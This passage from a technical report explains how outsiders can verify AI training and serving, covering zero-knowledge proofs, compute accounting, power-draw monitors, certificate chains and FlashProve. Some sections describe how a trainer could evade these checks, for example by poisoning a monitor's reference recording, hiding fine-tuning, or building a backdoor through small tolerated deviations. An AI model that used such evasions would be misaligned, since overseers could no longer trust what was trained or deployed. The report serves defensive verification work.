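| (1, 4) | (107, 243) | (107, 238) | The verifier rejects |

The trainer must therefore commit to C before the verifier chooses r. The chance that a wrong product passes depends on the number of possible vectors. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, as the toy hash did with 97. With that prime, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 vectors, and the errors in any wrong row of C cancel for only 97 of them, so a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1 in 97. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for proving fine-tuning steps, uses a prime of about 77 digits, which makes the chance negligible.

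Freivalds' check is not enough to certify a training step. The verifier has to read the matrices A, B and C, which contain the trainer's weights and data, and the check covers only matrix products, while a training step also includes other operations.

### Commitments, sumcheck and lookup tables

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, identify three building blocks that recur in proofs about neural networks: commitments, sumcheck and lookups.

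The commitments are more flexible than a plain hash. The trainer turns a list of numbers into a formula that passes through them and commits to the formula. For example, the list (3, 4) becomes 3 + x, which gives 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. The trainer can later "open" the commitment at any point the verifier names, such as by showing that the formula gives 13 at x = 10. The trainer cannot give a different answer without breaking the commitment.

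Sumcheck lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The lower left entry of C above, for instance, is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43. Suppose the trainer has committed to the row (3, 4) as 3 + x and to the column (5, 7) as 5 + 2x. The check then runs as follows:

1. The trainer claims that the sum is 43 and sends the product of the two formulas, 15 + 11x + 2x².
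2. The verifier adds the product's values at x = 0 and x = 1. They are 15 and 28, which make 43.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 10. The product formula gives 325 there.
4. The trainer opens its two commitments at 10, which gives 13 and 25. Since 13 × 25 = 325, the verifier accepts.

A trainer who claimed 44 would need a false formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 44, such as 15 + 11x + 3x². At 10 this gives 425 instead of 325, so the verifier rejects it. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at no more than two points, so if the verifier picks at random from 97 numbers, a false formula has at most a 2 in 97 chance of passing.

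Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes only 12 rounds. In each round, the verifier does little work, while the trainer has to go through all the remaining terms. To check a whole matrix product, Liao and colleagues test it at one random point, much as Freivalds' check does, instead of repeating this process for every entry. The openings in step 4 would reveal something about the private numbers, so zero-knowledge versions hide the opened values too.

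Lookups deal with operations that are hard to express through addition and multiplication, such as the exponentials in a language model's attention. The trainer and verifier agree on a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table. It first packs each pair into a single number. Suppose the table then contains 3, 4 and 5, and the trainer used 3 twice and 5 once. The trainer commits to the counts 2, 0 and 1, the verifier picks a random number β, and they check that

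1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 3) + 0/(β + 4) + 1/(β + 5).

If the trainer had used 6, which is not in the table, no choice of counts would make the two sides equal except at a few values of β.

Lookup tables have to stay small enough to handle. Liao and colleagues use tables with 65,536 rows, which is too few for the range of numbers that attention can produce, so they split each input to the exponential into five parts, look up each part and multiply the results. This works because e^(a + b) = e^a × e^b.

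In all three methods, the verifier supplies random numbers as the proof proceeds. Many systems replace these numbers with hashes of everything the trainer has sent so far, so that anyone can check the proof later. This is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The trainer still cannot learn a number before fixing the claims it will test. It could change a claim and try again, but with a 77-digit prime it would have no realistic chance of success.

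### Folding the steps into one proof

A proof of a full training step covers the model's predictions, the gradient and the update. It refers to the old weights, the batch and the new weights through commitments, so it can take the place of a replay in the training record. The verifier then links the steps by matching commitments instead of hashes.

A million separate proofs would be tedious to store and check, so folding combines them. After the first step, the trainer has one ordinary proof. For the second step, it proves both that it computed the step correctly and that a verifier would accept the first proof. Checking the second proof therefore covers both steps, checking the third covers all three, and so on. The trainer keeps only the latest proof, whose size need not grow with the length of the run.

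Folding also removes the risk that spot checks will miss a false step. If one step in a million is false, 459 random replays will almost certainly miss it, but a trainer has no practical way to make a valid folded proof of that run. Honest mistakes also prevent a valid proof, so if a chip silently returns a wrong number, the trainer has to compute the step again.

The verifier still has to trust the program that translates a training step into equations. If the program leaves out a condition, false steps may pass. Xia and colleagues found such a gap in a rewritten version of zkLLM, a program for proving a model's outputs. The rewritten version rejected corrupted intermediate values but accepted changed weights, because its code did not tie the weights' values to the claim. Someone therefore has to review the translating program, just as someone has to review the code that a chip measures.

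The proofs also rely on mathematical assumptions. The commitments used by Liao and colleagues are secure only if nobody can solve a certain problem about elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could do. Commitments built from hashes probably avoid this weakness.

### What researchers have proved

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) introduced Kaizen, an early system that folded whole training runs, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. Their first version took 22 minutes to prove a step, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a later figure of about 15 minutes. At the later rate, proving a thousand steps for this very small model would take more than ten days. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about a tenth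 of a second, however long the run was.

Liao and colleagues then turned to language models, presenting their system under a new name, *VeriLoRA*, at a security conference in February 2026. It proves that steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, were computed correctly. On a single NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, proving one step took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Producing the commitments took a further 156 and 554 seconds, respectively.

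*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, reports faster proofs and covers more of the process. Its system also proves LoRA steps, but it includes the AdamW optimiser, controls how the trainer picks each batch, and folds the steps into a certificate for the whole run. It is unclear how the two systems compare, however, because according to Xia and colleagues the paper does not report its model's size.

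| System | What it proved | Time to prove a step | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training of an image classifier with 10 million weights | About 15 minutes | 0.1 seconds for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, on one GPU | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA steps for a model of unstated size, on two to four GPUs | 17 to 31 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds for the whole run |

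The VeriLoRA steps were much simpler than those of a commercial run. Each used a single training example, and the added weights affected only one of the several matrices in each layer. The optimiser was plain gradient descent, so the proof did not have to cover running averages like AdamW's.

Estimates of the slowdown differ. From the original figures, Xia and colleagues put a VeriLoRA proof at roughly 1,000 times the duration of an ordinary step. When they ran the public code themselves on a model with 7 billion weights, the ratio was much higher:

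| Length of the training example | Time to prove a step | Compared with the ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 times |
| 512 tokens | 76 seconds | 9,000 times |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 times |

Checking also took longer, at 12 to 47 seconds depending on the model and text length. Wang worked on both papers, so the higher figures do not come from a rival group. The ratio depends heavily on how fast the ordinary step runs, and here even the slowest took only about 0.02 seconds.

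A step of K2-Horizon's pre-training used 33.5 million tokens, equivalent to about 16,000 examples of 2,048 tokens each. If each example took as long to prove as in the last row of the table, one GPU would need about a month and a half to prove the step. That proving time is for a model about a fiftieth of K2-Horizon's size, with nearly all its weights frozen. If proving took 1,000 times as long as training, two months of training would take about 170 years to prove on the same chips.

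### Proving something about the finished model instead

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues avoided this computation by leaving the training steps out of the proof. In their protocol, an auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting text, and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer then commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights achieve the score it reports.

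The proof covers only the model's predictions, not gradients or updates, so a model trained for a million steps takes no more computation to prove than one trained for ten. For texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times are for the operations that the team benchmarked, not for a complete proof.

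The auditor can choose among many measures. For example, they can compare the model's errors on texts about two groups of people to test fairness, or score its answers to requests it should refuse. They can also supply a particular document and check whether the model predicts it suspiciously well, which may be a sign that the model memorised it.

The full title of *zkLLMPoT* includes the term "proof of training", but Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) use that term for a proof that someone trained a model correctly on a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* never refers to a training dataset. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their protocol "does not bind full backpropagation", the gradient calculations through which a model learns. A trainer who used forbidden data or copied a competitor's model could produce a valid proof just as easily as an honest one, so the protocol gives no evidence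 of procedural integrity.

A proof about the outcome of training can still be useful. Many customers care more about how well a model works than about its history, and a proof of every training step would not show how well it works. Proving the whole process also takes work that grows with the number of steps, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out, so a proof about the outcome may be the only practical kind for a large model. But it is better described as a certified test than as certified training, and like any other test it can miss a backdoor.

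### Why the proofs take so much computing

AI chips get much of their speed from multiplying short numbers, typically of 8 or 16 bits. VeriLoRA and similar systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits, so a chip has to break each multiplication into many smaller ones. Xia and colleagues write that, until recently, proof programs also did not use tensor cores, the parts of a GPU designed for AI arithmetic.

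Proving a step also increases the amount of data, because the proof has to cover every intermediate result, including the many that ordinary training can discard after use. For one VeriLoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, the program set aside about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, some 200 times the size of the weights at two bytes each. The work fits on a single GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. The trainer also has to commit to these data. In one hash-based scheme, committing to 1.1 gigabytes and proving the result took 463 seconds on a powerful server processor.

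Xia and colleagues timed six proof programs and found that the slowest part of the work depended on the system and the length of the text. In the VeriLoRA runs on the 7-billion-weight model, opening commitments took 47 percent of the time for 64 tokens but 26 percent for 2,048. Opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, while the time to open the commitments to intermediate results rose from 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens to 54.6 seconds for 2,048.

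That constant overhead is specific to fine-tuning with frozen weights. LoRA never changes the original model's weights, so the trainer can commit to them once and reuse that commitment at every step. Pre-training changes the weights at every step, so the trainer would have to commit to all of them again each time. The LoRA results therefore probably understate the overhead of proving pre-training.

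Memory is a hard limit. A VeriLoRA step on a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens did not fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte GPU, but an 80-gigabyte GPU completed it in 327 seconds.

Faster hardware may help, but speeding up one part of a proof often has little effect on total proving time. Xia and colleagues describe a system called Chimera that made sumcheck about 8 times as fast but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because the commitments then became the bottleneck. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, three had been tried on neural networks, none of which was a language model. Their own four changes to the zkLLM software reduced its proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. TensorZKP is more promising. It uses tensor cores and reports a 36-fold speed-up over ordinary GPU code, although not on a neural network.

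The trainer could also prove only a random sample of the steps. In a million-step run, checking 459 random steps gives a 99 percent chance of catching a trainer who falsified 1 percent of them. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as a step, proving 459 steps adds about 46 percent to the computing needed for the run. At 11,100 times, the proofs take as much computing as five more runs. Xia and colleagues recommend research on this approach, in which the trainer commits to everything during training and proves selected steps later. A June 2026 design for frontier runs also relies on such commitments. Unlike replay, this approach would keep the data and weights of the selected steps secret, but, like any spot check, it could miss falsified steps.

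### The proof and the run use different arithmetic

A proof system that calculates with remainders does not round, whereas floating-point training rounds constantly. Most systems therefore prove a fixed-point version of the computation, in which every number has the same number of decimal places and is stored as a whole number.

With three decimal places, for example, the program stores 0.123 as 123 and 0.456 as 456. Their product is 56,088, which stands for 0.056088. To return to three places, the trainer splits it:

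56,088 = 56 × 1,000 + 88

The prover keeps 56, which stands for 0.056, and uses a lookup to prove that the remainder, 88, is in the permitted range. A GPU with four significant digits would have stored 0.05609. Both answers are reasonable, but proving that 0.056 was computed correctly doesn't prove that the GPU's answer was.

Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, describe it as awkward that the trainer proves it exactly carried out a computation that only approximates the one it wanted. The proof ends with a commitment to fixed-point weights, so if the trainer delivers a model that it trained in floating point, the weights in the file will not match the commitment, and the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow. The differences can also grow from step to step, as they do when two types of GPU train the same model.

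The trainer could avoid the mismatch by doing the real training in fixed point as well. This would also save work, since ordinary training would then produce most of the numbers that the proof needs. But fixed point can lose very small changes. With 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest possible change to a weight is about 0.000015. An update of 0.000005 rounds to zero, so even a thousand such updates in a row would leave the weight unchanged. More digits would solve this but would require larger tables or more lookups.

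The measured loss in quality has so far been small. The approximations in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that small language models give nearly the same outputs with 12-bit whole numbers, but they consider it an open question whether such formats are accurate enough for training.

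A proof can also reproduce floating-point arithmetic exactly, including rounding. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions several systems that support floating-point operations while calculating exactly inside the proof. To match a real training step bit for bit, such a proof would need to add numbers in the same order as the GPUs did. The trainer would therefore need the same deterministic software that exact replay requires, in addition to the computation for the proof.

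### Proofs that allow for rounding

Bitan and colleagues instead changed sumcheck itself. In their version, the trainer and the verifier both use ordinary approximate arithmetic, and the verifier accepts two values if they are close enough. In the earlier example, an honest trainer might report the sum as 43.0004, and a verifier with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept it.

The tolerance gives a dishonest trainer a chance to cheat. In ordinary sumcheck, a false claim stays false unless the verifier's random number happens to make it true, which is very unlikely. In the approximate version, the error can shrink gradually over several rounds. If the trainer's claim is wrong by 1 and lucky random numbers cut the error tenfold in each of three rounds, the error falls to 0.001 and the verifier doesn't detect it. Bitan and colleagues prove that an error is very unlikely to escape detection this way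 if it starts out large enough compared with the tolerance.

However, the theorem guarantees the verifier a good chance of catching an error only above a certain size, which can exceed the rounding error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. To catch errors of a fixed size in longer sums, the prover and verifier both need to calculate with more digits.

Their protocol covers single sums, and they left whole computations to later work. In November 2026, Das and colleagues extended the method to computations with many layers of additions and multiplications. They choose the tolerance for each layer by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the final answer has only a small probability of shrinking below the tolerance along the way. They also give a zero-knowledge version.

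This work is still theoretical, and a language model would be a hard case for it. The number of digits that Das and colleagues need for their guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the computation. A training step passes forward and backward through dozens of network layers, each containing several layers of arithmetic, so the 16-bit numbers used in ordinary training would have far too few digits. Operations other than addition and multiplication, such as exponentials, would need separate treatment.

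Even a practical cryptographic proof would certify only that each update was close to the exact one. A trainer could still push the weights slightly in a direction of its choice at every step, as it can when a verifier replays steps and accepts small differences. To rule out a backdoor built up this way, someone would have to show that a million permitted deviations cannot add up to a harmful change.

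## Training outside the record and changes after it

Even an exact proof of every recorded step leaves out any training the trainer chose not to record. Suppose a trainer finishes a fully certified run in March. In April it fine-tunes a copy of the model on undeclared data for an afternoon, and in May it deploys that copy under the certified model's name. The certificate is still valid because the March run has not changed. To rule this out, a verifier needs evidence of what the trainer's chips were doing the rest of the time, of every later change to the weights, and of which weights the trainer is using to answer users.

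### Accounting for every chip

Training takes chip time, so a verifier can look for undeclared runs by checking what each chip was doing at each hour. This matters even for a certified run, because a replay or a proof shows that the declared inputs lead to the recorded weights, but the chips may also have done other work. Suppose a verifier replays some steps on identical machines and finds that a step takes 4.0 seconds, while the trainer's log shows an average of 4.4 seconds over a million steps. The extra 0.4 seconds per step add up to 4.6 days of time on the whole cluster. On 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, that is 1.8 million GPU-hours. Network delays or a second job could explain the difference.

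Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose accounts of this kind for a whole company. They want to verify that AI companies are devoting less computing to making models more capable, but the same accounts would help to find hidden training. The process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and owner. For research jobs, it also logs the code, the datasets and any other jobs they started. For jobs that answer requests, it logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the text later fed into training.
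2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, separates work on capabilities from everything else, and estimates how much chip time was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate.
4. An outside auditor checks them.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. A company with a million chips has 336 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and 6 percent of that is about 20 million, nearly as much as the 21 million or so that Meta's cluster supplied in 54 days. Accounting with a 6 percent error would limit hidden training but could not rule it out, and an afternoon of fine-tuning would be far too small to notice.

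The accounts also cover only the chips the auditor knows about. External compute, such as another company's chips, is one of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most. Tracking where chips are would help a little. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA plans location checks for AI cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. The article cites an estimate that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building or the user.

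### Sensing training from outside

A company could hide a run by listing its chips as idle spares, but a chip that is training draws more current than an idle one. An outsider can measure the current without relying on the company's software.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea with a Rogowski coil, a loop around a cable that senses the current without touching the circuit. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current while a GPU was idle, training a model, or running a finished model to answer requests (inference). A statistical model learned the current patterns of idling and inference and flagged anything else, so the verifier needs no examples of forbidden training or of ways to disguise it.

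The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson used five strategies to disguise it. In a continuous test, training alternated with declared inference on the same GPU. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would send the verifier about 1,860 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate per GPU could plausibly be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. The verifier could ignore alarms unless many GPUs raise them together, as they would in a large training run, but it would then miss small fine-tuning jobs.

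The method also depends on an accurate reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the GPU's idle time, which is an obvious failure. A corrupt recording is more dangerous because the failure is harder to notice. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the "permitted" work, the monitor learns to treat training as normal and can then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier therefore has to control what the GPU runs during the recording.

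*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) explains why an outside probe may work better than a GPU's built-in sensors. Reading those sensors once a second reliably detects training if the operator is not trying to hide it. But an operator who accepts slower training may be able to hide it among inference so well that even better analysis of those readings would not detect it. The researchers therefore tested a verifier's probe that can take millions of readings per second, attaching it to the power supply of a single GPU. They collected 1,610 recordings, 680 of them from attempts to fool the probe. Kimpson's outside monitor caught every episode of training that alternated with inference, but a determined operator could try other ways to hide it. Hiding a large run would still be expensive because the training would be slower.

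Kimpson treated all training as forbidden, so the results apply best to chips that a company lists as idle or as serving customers. They do not show whether a monitor could detect a second run on a cluster that is already training a declared model. A verifier would need other evidence to detect that, such as traffic between machines.

### A chain of certificates

Developers make most changes after a run openly. They routinely fine-tune a model, merge it with others or compress it before release. Each change produces new weights with a new hash, so the old certificate does not cover the file that customers use, however similar the two models are.

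The developer can solve this by obtaining a certificate for each change and linking the certificates through their hashes. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, propose such links for every stage from the collection of raw data to the model's answers. The input to each stage must be the output of the one before. When they wrote, they knew of no system that covered every stage. They also found that existing methods could not fully verify how developers turn raw data into a training set.

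Here is a chain for a small family of models, with two-digit hashes. A real certificate would also identify the data, code and settings.

| Certificate | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 05 (random starting weights) | Pre-training | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | Fine-tuning on conversations | 42 |
| 3 | 17 | Fine-tuning on computer code | 65 |
| 4 | 42 and 65 | Merging | 08 |
| 5 | 08 | Compression | 33 |

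A customer receives a file with the hash 33 and works backwards. Certificate 5 shows that it came from 08, which came from 42 and 65. Both came from 17, and 17 came from the random starting weights. Suppose that someone alters the merged model before compressing it. The altered file has a different hash, say 09, so an accurate certificate for the compression has to list 09 as its input. No other certificate lists 09 as its output, so the customer can see where the chain breaks.

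The usual form of compression is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. If a program rounds to the nearest 0.1, it turns the weights 0.234 and −0.071 into 0.2 and −0.1, which it can store as the whole numbers 2 and −1. At four bits per weight, a model with 405 billion weights shrinks from 810 gigabytes to about 203. Nobody can reverse the rounding, so a customer who has only the compressed file cannot reconstruct the original and check its hash. But a certifier with access to the original can easily repeat the compression and compare the results.

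The certificates in a chain can rest on different kinds of evidence. The certifier might have replayed a sample of the pre-training steps, relied on a chip's signature for the fine-tuning, and repeated the merge in full. The customer needs to know which method the certifier used for each operation, because one false certificate can invalidate the whole chain. If a chain has five certificates, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 10 percent.

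A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing the certified file. If a server loads the added weights from LoRA fine-tuning alongside the original model, the original file still has the certified hash, but the combined model may behave very differently. A certificate for a deployed model should therefore list every set of weights the server loads. It should also include a hash of the model's standing instructions, which can also change its behaviour.

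If a verifier later finds a false step in the pre-training, all the models descended from it are suspect. The hashes identify each model's parents but not its descendants, so someone has to keep a searchable collection of certificates, similar to the public logs of web certificates, to find the affected models.

### Which model is answering

Customers who download a model can hash the file themselves, but many people use models that run on a company's servers, and they receive only text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the reply. Users can't reliably tell from the quality of the text which model wrote it.

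Auditors also need to know whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. Proof of which version is running would help them find out, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes such proof as commercially useful and feasible with current methods.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that does this with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. For each reply, it can then prove that those weights produced the text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the results of a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights:

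| Part of the process | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |

FlashProve is fast partly because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, and the work of proving grows with that smaller number. FlashProve also waits until a reply is complete, so it can process all the tokens together instead of one at a time. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the rate of 110 tokens per second requires a batch of 24 requests. For a single request, the rate falls to about 17 tokens per second, so proving 1,000 tokens takes about a minute. Constantin (2026) reports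 in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens.

Proving a reply with FlashProve still takes much more GPU time than producing one with vLLM, a common program for running language models. The ratio was about 72 across runs and about 94 at the heaviest load the team tested. The comparison is imperfect because FlashProve used a version of the model with 4-bit weights, while vLLM used 8-bit numbers and ran on eight GPUs.

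A provider could reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of replies. Proving one reply in a hundred would add 70 to 95 percent to the GPU time, and proving one in a thousand would add 7 to 9.5 percent. As with training steps, the provider must sign every reply before it learns which ones to prove. If it secretly uses a less expensive model for 1 percent of a million requests, the chance that 1,000 random checks all miss this is about 1 in 23,000. But if it substitutes another model for only one reply, the same number of checks would miss it 99.9 percent of the time.

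FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words, which is too few for long documents or most work by AI agents. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a competing system from the startup Attestable that handles about 16,000 tokens, according to early test results. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that its method is secure, but does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

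These proofs would be hard to apply to training. FlashProve needs only one commitment for millions of requests, but pre-training would need a new one at every step. At 39 minutes each, a million commitments would take about 74 years.

Connecting a reply to a training certificate also requires showing that two different fingerprints come from the same weights. The certificate ends with an ordinary hash of the weights, whereas FlashProve uses its own kind of commitment. A certifier with access to the weights could compute both from the same file and sign a statement linking them. If the provider runs a 4-bit version, as in Anthropic's test, the compression also needs a certificate.

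Attested serving is another way to identify the model. The approved program on the server can hash the weights it loads and include the hash in the hardware's signed report. The user's software checks this report before it sends a prompt. Anthropic has described a related system, Confidential Inference, in which only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read the user's data.

| | FlashProve | Attested serving |
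|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of the reply | 1.0 to 7.5 percent lower throughput in NVIDIA's test of a Qwen model |
| Length of a request | Up to 1,024 tokens | No special limit |
| What the user has to trust | The mathematics and the checking program | The chip makers, the firmware, the reviewed software and whoever guards the machines |
| Can it hide the prompt from the provider? | No | Yes, if the approved software doesn't pass it on |

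Unlike FlashProve so far, attested serving is practical for everyday use. But a provider that owns its servers has physical access to the hardware that produces the attestations. Occasional cryptographic proofs would give a user who suspects such a provider stronger evidence than attestation does.

Proofs of replies could also help regulators find hidden training. Razzaq lists this among Anthropic's suggested uses, since a regulator might want to confirm that chips are serving customers. A company that says most of its chips are serving customers could prove a random sample of the replies. The regulator would then estimate the GPU-hours needed for all the replies and compare this with the company's accounts. But a company with unusually efficient software would need fewer hours than the regulator expects, and it could use the rest for hidden training.

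## Choosing between certifiers and cryptographic evidence, and combining them

A verifier who wants to know which model wrote a reply can ask for a cryptographic proof or a chip's signature. To check a whole training run, the verifier can also use human auditors. The table compares all three options for a trainer that keeps a full training record.

| | Human auditors | Trusted hardware | Cryptographic proofs |
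|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the verifier must trust | The auditors and their supervisors | Chip makers, firmware authors, code reviewers and whoever guards the machines | The mathematics and the reviewers of the proof program |
| What the trainer reveals | Data, code and weights for the steps the auditors check | The training software, to its reviewers | Commitments and, in existing systems, the model's design |
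| Added cost | Deterministic software, replay of some steps, and fees | Training that takes 10 to 13 percent longer in well-configured tests on one machine | About 1,000 to 11,000 times the computing of each proved step |
| When a fault comes to light | When an auditor replays the false step, which may be never | At start-up if the software is unapproved; later tampering may escape | When the trainer has to prove the false step |
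| How the scheme fails | Bribes, carelessness, leaks or a break-in | A stolen key, a firmware flaw or a physical attack | A condition missing from the proof program, or broken mathematics |
| Would anyone notice? | Perhaps, since another auditor can repeat the check | Probably not from the signature | Not from the proof, but experts can inspect the program |

The last two rows matter most to a verifier who expects a determined cheat. If a bribed auditor approves a false step, a second auditor can replay it, provided the trainer still has the checkpoint. A signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, and nobody can check the signed step afterwards unless the trainer also kept a record that others can replay. A gap in a proof program doesn't show in the proofs either, but once someone finds it, a trainer that kept its data can prove the same steps again with a corrected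 program.

People can also make judgements that chips and proofs cannot. The proposal *we need 3rd party training run assessments* would have outsiders inspect the fine-tuning data, the reinforcement learning tasks and the texts the model wrote during training, and review the decisions the developer made in response to what it saw during the run. According to the proposal, developers can protect secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, by keeping the analysis on their own machines. A short secret, such as an unusual training method, is harder to protect because an assessor can remember it.

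### The price of certifying one run

Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model with 405 billion weights, about the size and price of Meta's largest Llama 3 run. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, used this example to price a scheme of their own. Other published figures allow a rough comparison with auditors, trusted hardware and earlier proof systems:

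| Route | Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Deterministic software for exact replay | $1.6–8.2 million | Slowdown measured on a model with 7 billion weights, then scaled up |
| Auditors | Replay of 1 percent of the steps | $1 million | Estimated as 1 percent of the run's price |
| Auditors | Fees for a level 3 or 4 audit | Several million dollars a year | Loose estimate for a whole company |
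| Trusted hardware | Confidential mode | $10–13 million | Slowdown measured on one machine with eight GPUs, then scaled up |
| Proofs | Every step | $100 billion to $1.1 trillion | Lower ratio estimated and higher ratio measured, both on LoRA steps, then scaled up |
| Proofs | 459 random steps in a million | $46–510 million | The same two ratios |

If "several million" means three to five, the auditors cost about $6 million to $14 million in total. Part of that pays for deterministic software, which the trainer may want anyway because it helps engineers find faults. But auditors see the most secrets. If the company puts the chance of a leak at 5 percent and values the model at its training cost, the expected loss adds $5 million.

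Trusted hardware reveals much less, but its cost is the least certain. The measured slowdown does not include traffic between machines, where confidential mode may slow training far more, and the cost estimate excludes guards and code reviews. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training.

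VeriLoRA-style proofs would take too much computation for a run of this size, even for a small sample of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check only a sample of the numbers within each sampled step and add evidence from outside the trainer's computers.

### A specification, a tap and sampled proofs

Their design covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It works as follows:

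1. Before training, the trainer writes a specification of one complete training step. This includes the model's layers, the precision of the numbers, the way machines exchange results and the seed for shuffling the data. The trainer publishes a hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one step on them from the starting weights and proves that it followed the specification.
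3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. The trainer publishes these hashes in a linked chain. Meanwhile, a separate device hashes the messages that pass between machines.
4. The auditor signs the end of a stretch of the chain, which fixes its contents, and only then reveals which steps and values to check.
5. The trainer repeats the relevant calculations and proves that the chosen values match the hashes and follow from the specified operations.

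The auditor sees hashes and proofs but not the data, the weights or the specification. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the public information reveals only the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs carried out, including the rounding, so the trainer does not need a fixed-point version of the model. Freivalds' check would reject honest results because of this rounding, so the auditor instead samples entries from each matrix product and the trainer proves those one by one. A typical product in the 405-billion-weight model has 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 34 million entries. At the assumed proving speed, 1,024 GPUs would need almost 14 hours to prove them all but about 7 seconds to prove a sample of 4,605.

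If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks all miss is

0.99^4,605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the checks miss it 63 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge no firm guarantee against changes to fewer than 1 percent of entries. They rely on the other hashes and the network evidence to make such changes harder to hide. They do not settle how small a change could be and still be useful.

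### Records of a run that never happened

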